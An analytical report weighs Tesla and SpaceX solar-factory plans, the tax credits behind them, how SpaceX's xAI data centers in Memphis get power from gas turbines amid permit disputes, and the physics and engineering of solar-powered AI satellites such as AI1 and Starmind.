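Those payments, the Section 45X tax credits, are worth more to Tesla than the tariffs are likely to cost it. A manufacturer earns 7 cents per watt of modules, 4 cents per watt of cells and $12 per square meter of wafers (about 5 cents a watt). A company that makes all three earns 16 cents a watt, more than the price of a finished panel in China. On 100 GW a year, that would be $16 billion annually.

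The credits shrink from 2030 and end after 2032, but Tesla expects the Texas plant to start commercial production in the first quarter of 2029 and to reach its full staff of 9,712 only in 2033. If output rises in step with staff, the plant would earn the following credits:

| Year | Staff, share of final | Credit, share of full rate | Credits earned, share of a full year's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
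| 2030 | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| 2031 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 2032 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 2033 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Over its life, the plant would earn the equivalent of one full year's credits, or $1.6 billion for every 10 GW of capacity. Running at full output from the start of 2029 would earn it two and a half times as much. The staffing figures rise in equal steps, so they may be a consultant's placeholder. But the figures still show that Tesla has a strong reason to hurry that is unrelated to AI.

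The application also cites Section 48D, a 35% credit on the cost of chip factories that covers solar ingots and wafers too. Congress limited it to projects that start construction by the end of 2026, so Tesla has a reason to start building within weeks.

Under the 2025 tax law, companies can't claim the production credits if they are under Chinese control or buy too much of their material from suppliers that are. For solar components sold in 2026, at least half of the material cost has to come from other suppliers, rising to 80% in 2029. This favors a company that makes its own wafers and cells. The limit applies to the materials in the product, not the machines that make it, so Tesla can equip a factory with Chinese machines and still qualify, provided the supplier doesn't gain control over production.

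### Buying the machines

In March 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla was in talks to buy $2.9 billion of equipment from Chinese companies. The leading candidate was Suzhou Maxwell Technologies, best known for the machines that print metal contacts on solar cells. According to the financial site Parameter, Tesla was also considering Shenzhen S.C New Energy and Laplace Renewable Energy Technology. Trivium China judged in *Tesla turns to China in solar push* (2026) that Tesla would find it extremely difficult to make panels at the cost and scale it wanted without Chinese equipment.

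investingLive (2026) reports that the US exempted solar manufacturing equipment from tariffs because buyers had few alternatives. Tesla could therefore import Chinese machines without paying those tariffs, while tariffs on Chinese panels protected it from competition.

The Chinese government had more power to stop the deal, because some of the equipment needed its approval for export. Parameter reported that Suzhou Maxwell had applied for that approval. China has a reason to refuse, since the machines would help a foreign competitor, but its equipment makers also need customers now that Chinese panel companies have far too many factories.

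Tesla wanted delivery to Texas by autumn 2026. Its quarterly reports do not confirm the purchase. The *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) mentions only that site selection, construction and equipment buying "progressed" for solar and chip manufacturing. Even if the deal closed, $2.9 billion would be only a third of the $8.6 billion Tesla budgeted for equipment at its Texas plant.

### Tesla's Texas factory

The proposed plant, Project Crystal Sun, would stand on part of a 3,050-acre site in Fort Bend County, southwest of Houston. PV Tech's *Tesla plans US$10.1 billion vertically integrated solar cell plant in Texas* calls it the biggest single-site investment in US solar manufacturing. Tesla planned to spend $2.3 billion on the plant in 2026, $3.3 billion in 2027 and $4.5 billion in 2028.

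Tesla told Texas officials that without tax breaks the site would be less competitive than one in another state, which it did not name publicly. Electrek advised readers to treat the investment and the jobs as a negotiating position, since companies often use such applications to make places compete with each other. The tactic seems to have worked. *Tesla's $10B solar factory could get 35 years of tax breaks* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the local school district approved its part in September and that county commissioners approved four more agreements on October 22. Tesla still had not committed to Texas. In mid-November, *How Tesla's $10 Billion Factory Could Transform US Solar Production* (Sayers, 2026) gave 2029 as the expected opening date.

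Tesla's spending does not suggest a rush. It invested $2.5 billion in the first quarter and $5.8 billion in the second. In the third it invested $4.7 billion, when analysts had expected about $7.5 billion, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”*. These totals cover all of Tesla's investment, including car, battery and robot factories. In October the company cut its spending forecast for the year from over $25 billion to over $20 billion, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*. Tesla had still not chosen a site late in the year, so it had probably not spent much of the $2.3 billion planned for Fort Bend, unless it had already bought machines.

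The application gives no capacity in gigawatts, but the $10.1 billion cost allows a rough estimate. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer JinkoSolar announced a 56 GW plant that would make everything from ingots to modules for about $8 billion. At that price, $10.1 billion would buy about 71 GW. American construction costs more. T1 Energy is building a cell factory in Rockdale, Texas, at an estimated cost of $425 million, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2026). T1 has planned about 2.1 GW for the first phase, or 20 cents per watt of yearly capacity. At that rate, Tesla's budget would buy 50 GW of cells and leave nothing for ingots and wafers. The finished plant is therefore more likely to make 20 to 50 GW a year than 100.

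Tesla makes its solar panels in Buffalo, New York, at a plant whose capacity Construction Dive puts at just over 300 megawatts a year. In February 2026 it launched a panel of its own design, the TSP-415/420, which EnergyTrend's *Musk Unveils 100GW Solar Ambition at Davos* (2026) describes as completing Tesla's range of American-made solar panels, inverters and batteries. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports the first meaningful deliveries to customers. The panel has 18 separate power zones, three times the usual number for a home panel, so shade on one part reduces its output less. This is useful for houses with trees or chimneys nearby but has little to do with powering data centers.

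### SpaceX's cells for orbit

SpaceX moved faster than Tesla. The Real Deal (2026) reported that in mid-February crews were clearing land around SpaceX's Starlink factory in Bastrop County, east of Austin, while the county reviewed permits for a "Project Echo Solar Warehouse". By May the company was well into building a solar cell factory there. Bloomberg obtained permit filings that describe two floors, each able to make 5 GW of cells a year (*SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin*, 2026).

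On June 8, SpaceX announced that the site would become part of a much larger complex called Gigasat. At 11 million square feet, it would be a million square feet bigger than Tesla's nearby car factory, according to The Real Deal's *Musk’s SpaceX eyes 11M sf “Gigasat” factory in Bastrop County* (2026). TechRadar reports that it would make solar components, circuit boards and communications equipment as well as complete satellites. According to Tom's Hardware, SpaceX plans to have the first AI satellites by 2027, 1 GW of computing in orbit by the end of that year, and roughly ten times as much each year after that. A 10 GW cell factory would suit the 2028 target but be far too small for the 100 GW implied for 2029.

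Panels for satellites could use cells similar to those in ordinary panels, but they would have to be built differently. A 420-watt panel for a roof or solar farm weighs about 22 kilograms, most of it glass, because it has to survive hail and wind for 25 years or more. One gigawatt of these panels would weigh about 52,000 tonnes. A satellite's panels must be light enough to launch and able to fold inside a rocket. They don't face weather in orbit, but radiation gradually damages their cells, and panels that pass in and out of Earth's shadow heat and cool many times a day. Satellite builders have traditionally used gallium arsenide cells, which resist radiation better than silicon cells and produce more power from the same area. Gallium arsenide is far too expensive for gigawatts of capacity, so SpaceX almost certainly intends to use silicon.

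This division matters for Musk's argument about electricity on Earth, because SpaceX's 10 GW will not add to the supply there. It is less clear where Tesla's output will go. The tax application describes panels for solar farms, businesses and homes, but Internet Info Agency's *Tesla to Spend $2.9B on Chinese Solar Equipment* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the new capacity would mainly serve Tesla's own operations and SpaceX's satellites.

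### Whether 100 GW by 2029 is realistic

The largest Chinese companies have grown almost this fast. LONGi added 77 GW of wafer-making capacity in three years, going from 28 GW at the end of 2018 to 105 GW at the end of 2021. JinkoSolar had the first 14 GW of its 56 GW plant running within about a year of announcing the plant. These companies already had experienced engineers and nearby suppliers of machines, glass and chemicals. LONGi also did much less at the later steps, making only about 60 GW of modules a year by the end of 2021.

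Tesla would have to multiply its solar manufacturing capacity by seven every year for three years to grow from about 0.3 GW to 100 GW. Its history suggests a much slower pace. SolarCity, which Tesla bought in 2016, announced the Buffalo plant in 2014 with a target of 1 GW a year. More than a decade later, the plant can make about a third of that. Tesla's other main solar product, a roof made of solar tiles, remained an expensive niche product, according to Canary Media's *Tesla ditches solar roof — and embraces regular solar panels*. Buffalo isn't an entirely fair comparison, because Tesla let its solar business shrink while it concentrated on cars and batteries. It has since built battery factories in California and Shanghai with capacity to make 60 gigawatt-hours of Megapacks a year.

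Finding customers could be as hard as building the factories. Large solar farms totaling roughly 31 GW are expected in the United States in 2026. If developers install 30% more panel capacity than the farms' official ratings, those projects would need about 40 GW of panels. Rooftops add several gigawatts. Musk's 100 GW would be at least twice the US market, and American module makers already have more capacity than is needed to supply it. Demand may also weaken, because the 2025 tax law ended the main credit for solar farms starting construction after July 4, 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. To sell 100 GW a year, the companies would have to take business from nearly every competitor, export at prices close to China's, or use most of the panels themselves.

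Tesla and SpaceX are therefore very unlikely to meet the target by January 2029. Even if SpaceX fills both floors in Bastrop and Tesla opens Fort Bend on time, the companies would have about 10 GW of cell capacity by then, plus the capacity of Fort Bend's first lines. That would still be a large addition to an industry that could make about 3 GW of cells at the end of 2025. But most of it would go into orbit, and a data center that needs solar power before 2029 will have to get nearly all its panels from other companies.

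## How SpaceX powers its own data centers on the ground

SpaceX runs its data centers mostly on natural gas, with some grid power and Tesla batteries to keep the supply steady. It has to find electricity for its own chips, so its record is a direct test of Musk's claim that electricity limits AI. Between June 2025 and September 2026, its nameplate compute grew from 0.4 GW to 1.7 GW. In October, Musk said he was highly confident of adding another 10 GW in 2027.

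### Who owns the data centers and who rents them

xAI built the first of them, Colossus, in 2024, when it was a separate company. SpaceX announced on February 2, 2026 that it was buying xAI, according to PitchBook (2026). The purchase made a rocket company into one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, and it needed money to match. The stock-market listing in June supplied most of it, followed by a $25 billion bond issue. At the end of June, SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities. It had invested $15.8 billion in AI computing that quarter, compared with $1.17 billion for the rocket division, as Bavto (2026) notes.

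Other AI companies now rent much of the capacity. Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, an article for the website Live Trading News, gives these monthly payments:

| Tenant | Monthly rent |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion |
| Unnamed, from December 1, 2026 | $1.11 billion |
| Google | $0.92 billion |
| Reflection AI | $0.15 billion |
| Total | $3.43 billion |

Anthropic's rent is mainly for Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 chips and draws more than 300 megawatts. The lease runs to May 2029, but Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, say the Anthropic and Google deals have a 90-day cancellation policy, so SpaceX can't count on the full term. For now, the rents are greatly increasing SpaceX's revenue. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that revenue from the AI business rose from $2.56 billion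 in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third.

Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX to charge $30 billion to $50 billion a year for each gigawatt, because it can deliver a large cluster in three to five months. At these rents, the price of electricity hardly matters. Tripling it would add about $1.7 billion a year to the cost of a 1 GW site, but opening the site one month earlier would bring in at least $2.5 billion.

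### How Colossus gets its electricity

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis, Tennessee. xAI built it in 122 days and took another 92 to double it to 200,000 chips, according to Heffernan. The local utility could not connect such a large load that quickly. The site's first 150-megawatt substation started up in May 2025, about eight months after the first 100,000 chips. Until then, xAI relied heavily on gas turbines it had brought in on trailers.

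Colossus 2 opened in January 2026 on the southern edge of Memphis. Its power plant is about a kilometer away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Ontiveros and colleagues say xAI chose that location to avoid permitting. They counted 27 turbines there in February 2026 (about 495 megawatts) and 69 in July (more than 1.2 gigawatts). Next to Colossus 2, SpaceX was putting up a building called Minihard for another 220,000 GB300 chips. Construction above ground began in March, and Ontiveros and colleagues expected the building to reach 450 to 500 megawatts in about five months.

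A rough sum suggests how closely power and chips matched in the middle of the year:

- turbines in Southaven: 1.2 GW
- planned grid connections at Colossus 1: 0.3 GW
- turbines with permits at Colossus 1: 0.25 GW
- total supply: about 1.75 GW
- demand at full load: 1.4 GW of nameplate compute × 1.2 for cooling and other overhead = about 1.7 GW

The sum leaves out any grid supply to Colossus 2, and the overhead ratio is an assumption. Still, SpaceX seems to have had little power to spare. It was installing chips about as fast as it could power them, as we would expect of a company trying to expand quickly if Musk's claim is right.

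Heffernan lists three sources of power still to come: a 1.2 GW gas plant that has its permits and should be complete by July 2027, a 900 MW joint venture with the turbine supplier Solaris, and a direct line from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned power company. TVA approved the line on August 20, 2026. Some of these sources probably overlap with the turbines already in Southaven, so they shouldn't all be added to the total.

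The sites also have 3.3 gigawatt-hours of Megapacks, according to Heffernan. These batteries could run the sites for about two hours, whereas a solar-powered data center needs about 14 hours of storage. They smooth out swings in the chips' power demand and provide backup if a turbine fails. *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, from the newsletter ekavc, also describes them as paired with gas turbines, not solar. xAI spent $506 million with Tesla in 2025, mostly on Megapacks, according to Electrek (2026).

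Solar power plays a very small part. In late 2025 xAI proposed a solar farm of about 30 megawatts beside Colossus 1. At the American capacity factor, it would supply 7 megawatts on average, about 2% of what the data center uses.

### Turbine permits and air pollution

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and react in sunlight to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Colossus 1 is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that already had a refinery, a steel mill and other heavy industry close by. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, photographed 35 turbines at the site from the air. None had an air permit. The law center estimated the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, probably more than any other industrial site in the city.

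xAI maintained that the turbines were temporary and that it was following the law. The Shelby County Health Department agreed that portable turbines did not need a permit if they stayed in one place for less than a year. xAI also promised that its permanent turbines would have catalysts to turn most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. City officials tested the air in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but opponents objected that the tests had left out ozone.

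Regulators have since made decisions in favor of both sides. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 megawatts at Colossus 1, and community groups appealed. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a national rule rejecting the legal reasoning behind the exemption and confirming that large portable turbines need air permits too. In March, Mississippi regulators approved 41 turbines in Southaven despite residents' complaints about fumes and noise.

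The approval did not settle whether xAI had been allowed to run turbines in Southaven before it had a permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued the company in federal court over those turbines. The site had 69 turbines in July, while the permit covered 41. The permitted plant averages 29 megawatts per turbine, but those on site in July averaged about 18, so many were probably small temporary units that the permanent ones will replace. Action News 5, a Memphis television station that Heffernan cites, reported at the end of July that SpaceX would remove turbines from the site.

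The dispute bears on Musk's claim because it concerns the method that let xAI avoid waiting for the grid. xAI had the turbines, gas and chips, but for part of the time it lacked permission and went ahead on a contested reading of the law. A competitor that read the law more cautiously might have waited months longer for the same amount of power.

### The 2027 targets

SpaceX has reported these totals, according to its August call and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*:

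| Date | Nameplate compute |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | 0.4 GW |
| September 30, 2025 | 0.6 GW |
| March 31, 2026 | 1.0 GW |
| June 30, 2026 | 1.4 GW |
| September 30, 2026 | 1.7 GW |

Growth slowed slightly in the third quarter, to 0.3 GW from 0.4 GW in the second. The targets went up anyway.

| | August 4 call | October 20 call |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Over 2 GW | 2.5 to 3 GW |
| Added during 2027 | Not stated | 10 GW or more |
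| End of 2027 | Closer to 10 GW than 5 | 13 GW or more |
| Power and cooling | 20 GW online by end of 2027, probably about 15 | 20 GW added in 2027, "difficult" |

Published transcripts of the October call differ in two places. Cape Fear Advisors compared three and found that two had SpaceX reaching 2.2 GW by the end of October, while the other had nearly 2 GW. Two had it switching on 220,000 chips a month, and one had 20,000. The 20,000 figure must be an error, because that many chips would add only about 0.04 GW a month. Neither difference affects the 2027 targets, and EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) also reports about 10 GW for that year.

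Musk's September 25 list of chips, which Heffernan reproduces, provides a check on the nearer target. The sites had 200,000 older H100 and H200 chips, 140,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. Including their share of the servers' power, these draw roughly 1.3, 1.7 and 2.0 kilowatts each, respectively, or 1.4 GW in all. Musk expected the next batch of 220,000 GB300s within a week, which would add 0.44 GW and bring the total to 1.8 GW. The reported 1.7 GW is therefore plausible if most of that batch was in place at the end of September.

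A second batch, due in November, would raise the total to about 2.3 GW. Reaching 2.5 GW by year-end therefore depends on a third batch, which Musk expected in late December "if we get lucky".

Adding 10 GW in 2027 would be far harder, because SpaceX would have to add 0.83 GW a month, two to three times the rate it claimed for October and about eight times the rate it achieved in the third quarter. Ontiveros and colleagues nevertheless concluded in August that SpaceX was on track for about 10 GW in total by the end of 2027, which is still 3 GW below the October target. They compared possible sites with the gas equipment that more than 30 suppliers could deliver each quarter. SemiAnalysis sells this data to investors, who can't easily check it, but its satellite counts at Southaven support the idea that SpaceX builds unusually fast.

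### Where 12 GW of electricity would come from

At the same overhead ratio of 1.2, another 10 GW of nameplate compute would need about 12 GW of power. That is nearly as much as the average increase in US electricity generation in 2026. Memphis could not supply it, and Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX to look across the country for land with easy permitting and access to gas. They think the expansion will rely heavily on power generated on site.

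S&P Global's costs for West Texas, scaled up to 12 GW, show why SpaceX would choose gas for this.

| | Solar and batteries | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 52 GW | 12 GW, before reserves |
| Batteries | 173 GWh | none |
| Construction cost | $95 billion | $28 billion |

The solar farms alone would exceed what developers planned to build in the United States in 2026. SpaceX would also have to buy a large share of the batteries installed in the country.

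Gas turbines are also in short supply. Meeting 12 GW of demand requires 16 to 20 GW of turbines, including the reserve that the International Energy Agency recommends for isolated sites. That is most or all of what GE Vernova planned to make in 2026. SpaceX can reduce the number by connecting some sites to the grid and by using piston engines or fuel cells, but it would still need more turbines than any single buyer could expect to get.

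### The turbine-blade foundry

Around September 2026, Musk described a foundry where SpaceX would cast its own turbine blades, and claimed it would save 18 months. Since blades are the scarce part, a customer that supplies its own could in principle get a turbine sooner without taking one from another buyer, provided the manufacturer has everything else ready. That makes the foundry more useful to the country than outbidding a utility for a place in the turbine queue. Cape Fear Advisors report that SpaceX was casting blades itself by the October call.

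SpaceX has relevant experience, because its Raptor rocket engines use turbines to drive the fuel and oxygen pumps, and it already had a foundry for the heat-resistant alloys those turbines need. But a rocket engine runs for minutes at a time, while a data center turbine has to run for thousands of hours between overhauls. Over that time, hot blades slowly stretch under the force of rotation. A blade can pass a short test and still fail a year later, and a broken blade can wreck the whole machine. The turbine's manufacturer might also refuse to honor its warranty if the customer supplied the blades.

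Ontiveros and colleagues use a conservative rental price that comes to about $12 billion a year for each gigawatt. At that price, if the 18-month head start is real, it would bring in $18 billion for a 1 GW site, while the gas plant that powers the site would cost about $2.3 billion. SpaceX could scrap most of the blades it cast and still profit from starting early. But the calculation assumes that the chips are also available 18 months sooner and that regulators let the turbines run.

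### What Musk named as the limit

On the August call, Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley asked Musk how confident he was of getting the permits, chips and turbines for 2027. Musk cited the 20 GW target for power and cooling and said SpaceX expected a very significant share of Nvidia's chips. He did not mention permits. According to the SpaceX transcript, he aimed to have "far more power, cooling and electrical equipment than we have GPUs" (AI chips), because the chips cost so much more.

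The costs support him. Cape Fear Advisors estimate that SpaceX spends $22.5 billion to $34.5 billion on each gigawatt of computing. A spare quarter of a gigawatt of gas capacity would add about $0.6 billion, or 2% to 3%, to that cost. Any company that can get the equipment should therefore overbuild its power supply, so a power surplus at SpaceX in 2027 would be better evidence of good planning than of plentiful electricity.

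Later in the same session, Musk explained why computing would stay expensive: "Limiting factor currently is memory." He said memory output was growing about 20% a year and demand 200% or more. Less than seven months earlier, at Davos, he had called electricity the "limiting factor." He now described building data centers on the ground as "a trivial problem" compared with building reusable rockets. Musk had reason to play down the difficulty of finding power, because his audience of shareholders wanted to hear that SpaceX could expand quickly. But the company was backing the statement with most of its investment budget.

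xAI's experience supports a narrower version of the Davos claim. Electricity was hard enough to get that the company trucked in turbines, built a power plant in another state, fought over permits and started casting blades. These measures worked, and nameplate compute more than quadrupled in 15 months. For a company willing to pay almost any price and take legal risks, a shortage of electricity was an obstacle that took months to get around.

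Getting enough chips and money looks harder. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the chips for the 2027 plan would cost the equivalent of 29% to 58% of Nvidia's current yearly revenue, compared with 16% for Nvidia's largest direct customer. It estimates that the year's expansion would cost at least $225 billion in total. SpaceX invested $19.6 billion in the third quarter, and analysts cited by Gerut did not expect its yearly investment to reach $200 billion by 2028.

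## How a solar-powered AI satellite would work

A solar-powered AI satellite would make electricity from sunlight, use it to run AI chips, and radiate the chips' heat into space as infrared light. Musk said a solar panel yields five times as much energy in space as on the ground, which is about right. Cooling is possible, although each satellite would need radiators covering roughly half a tennis court. By early December 2026, nobody had flown a satellite with close to the computing power SpaceX plans.

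SpaceX showed its first design, AI1, on June 8, 2026, four days before its shares began trading. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) gives enough figures to trace how energy moves through the satellite at full power.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching 600 square meters of panels | about 820 kW |
| Electricity from the panels | 150 kW |
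| Heat from the chips and other electronics | about 150 kW |
| Heat the radiators can shed | about 154 kW |

SpaceX expects its panels to produce 250 watts per square meter, about 18% of the sunlight that hits them, so supplying 150 kilowatts would take 600 square meters of panels. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the radiators would have to shed about as much power as the panels supply. The satellite would send its results by laser to the Starlink network, which would relay them to the ground.

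### Five times as much energy

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter. On the ground it delivers about 1,000 at best, the intensity manufacturers use to rate their panels. A satellite can also spend more time in sunlight. In the right orbit it could generate power almost constantly, while a good solar farm on the ground averages about 25% of its maximum output.

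- stronger sunlight: 1,361 ÷ 1,000 = 1.36
- more time in the light: 100% ÷ 25% = 4
- combined: 1.36 × 4 = 5.4

A 420-watt panel on such a farm would produce about 2.5 kilowatt-hours a day. In orbit, the same panel would produce about 13.7.

The right orbit is a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. A satellite there passes close to both poles, and Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the orbit so that it keeps facing the Sun through the year. But Earth's axis is tilted, so the orbit doesn't face the Sun squarely in every season. At 600 kilometers, roughly AI1's altitude, a satellite would pass through Earth's shadow for up to 20 minutes of each 97-minute orbit during about three months of the year. It would lose about 4% of the year's sunlight, which would lower the advantage from 5.4 to 5.2. It would also have to carry a small battery or slow its chips in the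 shadow.

In *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, an account of Google's own satellite project, Beals (2025) gives a larger advantage than Musk does, saying a panel in orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on the ground. Both figures are defensible, though Musk's is cautious. The 25% is measured against a solar farm's AC rating. If the farm has 30% more panel capacity than that rating, as in the estimate for China, each panel yields only about 19% of its own rating, and the advantage of orbit rises to about seven times. Compared with the average Chinese solar farm, it would be about ten times.

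### Why that doesn't mean a fifth of the cost

Panels are a small part of what a data center costs. In the West Texas example, a 1 GW site without a grid connection needed 4.3 GW of panels. In orbit, about 0.8 GW of panels with the same rating would be enough. At 10 to 30 cents a watt, needing 3.5 GW less would save $0.4 billion to $1 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors put SpaceX's spending on 1 GW of computing at $22.5 billion or more.

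Near-constant sunlight saves more on batteries than on panels. The Texas site needed 14.4 gigawatt-hours of batteries, worth about $3 billion. Even if the site's panels and batteries cost nothing in orbit, the saving would be $7.9 billion, and SpaceX would still have to pay for launches, radiators and satellite bodies. Satellite panels are also likely to cost more per watt than ordinary ones.

The comparison with solar power on the ground also makes orbit look better than it should. The fivefold advantage is real, but few large data centers rely on ground solar, and SpaceX's own do not.

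### Getting rid of the heat

SpaceX's *STARMIND*, the company's page about its planned satellites, promises "superior cooling" because heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space". Space is cold, but a vacuum is a good insulator, which is why vacuum flasks keep coffee hot. On Earth, air or water carries heat away from a data center. A satellite has neither around it, so its heat can leave only as radiation.

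The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here P is the radiated power in watts and A is the radiating area in square meters. T is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, which has an emissivity of 1. Take a flat radiator at 60°C, or 333 kelvins, with an emissivity of 0.9:

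- one side: 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 333⁴ = about 630 watts per square meter
- both sides: about 1,250 watts per square meter
- area needed for 175 kilowatts: 175,000 ÷ 1,250 = 140 square meters

Temperature matters a great deal because the law raises it to the fourth power.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square meter, both sides | Area for 175 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 40°C | 980 W | 178 m² |
| 60°C | 1,250 W | 140 m² |
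| 80°C | 1,590 W | 110 m² |

Hotter radiators can therefore be smaller and lighter, but the chips must be even hotter for heat to flow to the radiators. SpaceX designed AI1's radiators to shed 1,400 watts per square meter. With an emissivity of 0.9, they would have to run at about 69°C, which is demanding but plausible for liquid-cooled chips.

Radiators also absorb heat from direct sunlight, sunlight reflected by Earth, Earth's infrared glow and the rest of the satellite. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a paper on the limits of such spacecraft, subtracts this heat from what a radiator emits. Earth's glow alone would add about 110 watts per square meter to an upright radiator at 600 kilometers, raising the area needed at 60°C from 140 to about 152 square meters. If one side also faced the Sun and absorbed a fifth of the light, the area would grow to about 200 square meters. SpaceX plans to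 avoid this by keeping the radiators edge-on to the Sun.

The physics therefore allows the cooling SpaceX describes, but the benefit is smaller than "superior" suggests. SpaceX says its satellites would cut cooling power by a factor of ten because they would have pumps but no fans or chillers. A ground site with a power usage effectiveness of 1.2 uses at most a sixth of its electricity for cooling, and electricity is about a tenth of the site's total cost. Cutting that cooling power by nine-tenths would save no more than about 1.5% of the total cost, before paying for the radiators.

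Building the cooling system is harder than working out the physics. Liquid has to flow through thin panels that unfold after launch, and a leak could disable the satellite. Quartz (2026) reports that AI1 has spare pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids, tiny pieces of rock that travel fast enough to puncture a pipe. The main ammonia loops on the International Space Station can shed about 70 kilowatts of heat. AI1 would have to shed twice as much, though it weighs less than 1% as much as the station.

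*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes eliminating separate radiators by spreading the chips across the backs of thousands of small solar panels, each of which would shed its own heat. The chips would not add to the total heat, because a panel in sunlight has to shed the energy it absorbs whether that energy turns to heat in the solar cells or in a chip behind them. A panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight and radiates from both sides would settle at about 58°C, or slightly more with Earth's heat. The design needs no pumps, but a 16-megawatt satellite would need about 64,000 square meters of panels at AI1's output per square meter, so some chips would have to communicate over long distances.

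### AI1, Starmind and Kyber Galaxy

Starmind is SpaceX's planned network of up to one million AI satellites, which the US regulator licensed in November 2026. Heffernan (2026), in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, reports that the licensed satellites are considerably more powerful than AI1. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives their size. The Starmind areas in the table are estimates that assume the same output per square meter as AI1.

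| | AI1 | Starmind design in the license |
|---|---|---|
| Average computing power | 120 kW | 175 kW |
| Peak computing power | 150 kW | 250 kW |
| Span | 70 m (230 feet) | 70–75 m |
| Solar panels | 600 m² | 700–1,000 m² |
| Radiators | 110 m² | 125–180 m² |
| Mass | about 2 tonnes | not published |

Peak power rose by two-thirds but the span hardly grew, so SpaceX must be planning taller or more efficient panels, or batteries to cover the peaks.

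SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton implies that AI1 would weigh 2.1 tonnes based on its peak power, or 1.7 tonnes based on its average power. That is very light, since ordinary rooftop panels covering 600 square meters would weigh more than 6 tonnes on their own. The 70-kilowatt figure is a design goal for a satellite that Musk called "a draft version of Version One", so the finished satellite could easily weigh more.

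The extra power is probably due to newer chips. Musk described AI1 as a rack of computing in space. At the earlier figure of 2.0 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, a rack of 72 GB300 chips draws about 144 kilowatts. On the August call, SpaceX described the Starmind satellite as "essentially an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72", Nvidia's rack of 72 newer Rubin chips. Heffernan cites an Nvidia reference design for a 100-megawatt data center with about 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 72 chips would need 180 kilowatts, almost exactly Starmind's average power.

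Nvidia announced the space version of this rack, Kyber Galaxy, on December 1, 2026. It has 72 Rubin AI chips and 36 Vera processors, which manage the AI chips' work. According to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026), the modules plug into a central board instead of using cables. Nvidia is aiming for a third of the mass and volume of the ground version.

Kyber Galaxy weighs about half a tonne, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). That almost certainly excludes the radiators and solar panels, though TechSpot found this unclear. Nvidia says its partners provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch. If a satellite carrying Kyber Galaxy weighed 2.1 tonnes, like AI1, about 1.6 tonnes would remain for everything else, including more than 700 square meters of panels and radiators.

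Nvidia (2026) rates the system's peak speed at 3.6 exaflops, or 3.6 billion billion calculations a second, in a low-precision format for AI. Nvidia hasn't published the power draw. Even with plenty of electricity, a satellite would have to slow its chips if its radiators couldn't remove heat fast enough.

Musk also plans to use the simplified rack on the ground, where he expects it to cost less than the normal version. If he is right, designing computers for space will also lower the cost of the ground data centers that orbital ones are supposed to undercut.

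### Radiation

Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field protect chips on the ground from most of the fast particles that come from the Sun and deep space. In orbit, these particles gradually damage a chip. They can also flip a stored bit from 0 to 1, corrupt a calculation, or occasionally cause a short circuit that destroys the chip.

Google's tests suggest that gradual radiation damage is manageable. Engineers exposed Trillium, one of the company's own AI chips, to a proton beam. According to Beals, the high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part, but it began to show irregularities only after a dose of 2,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Google expects a shielded chip to receive 750 rads over a five-year mission. None of the lasting failures in the test came from accumulated dose, even at 15,000 rads. Nvidia's chips and memory may respond differently.

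Flipped bits would be a daily problem. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a paper on AI chips for satellites, cites an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day in low orbit.

- one gigabyte: 8 billion bits × 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 4 flips a day
- about 20,000 gigabytes, the high-bandwidth memory of 72 Rubin chips: 80,000 flips a day, or nearly one a second

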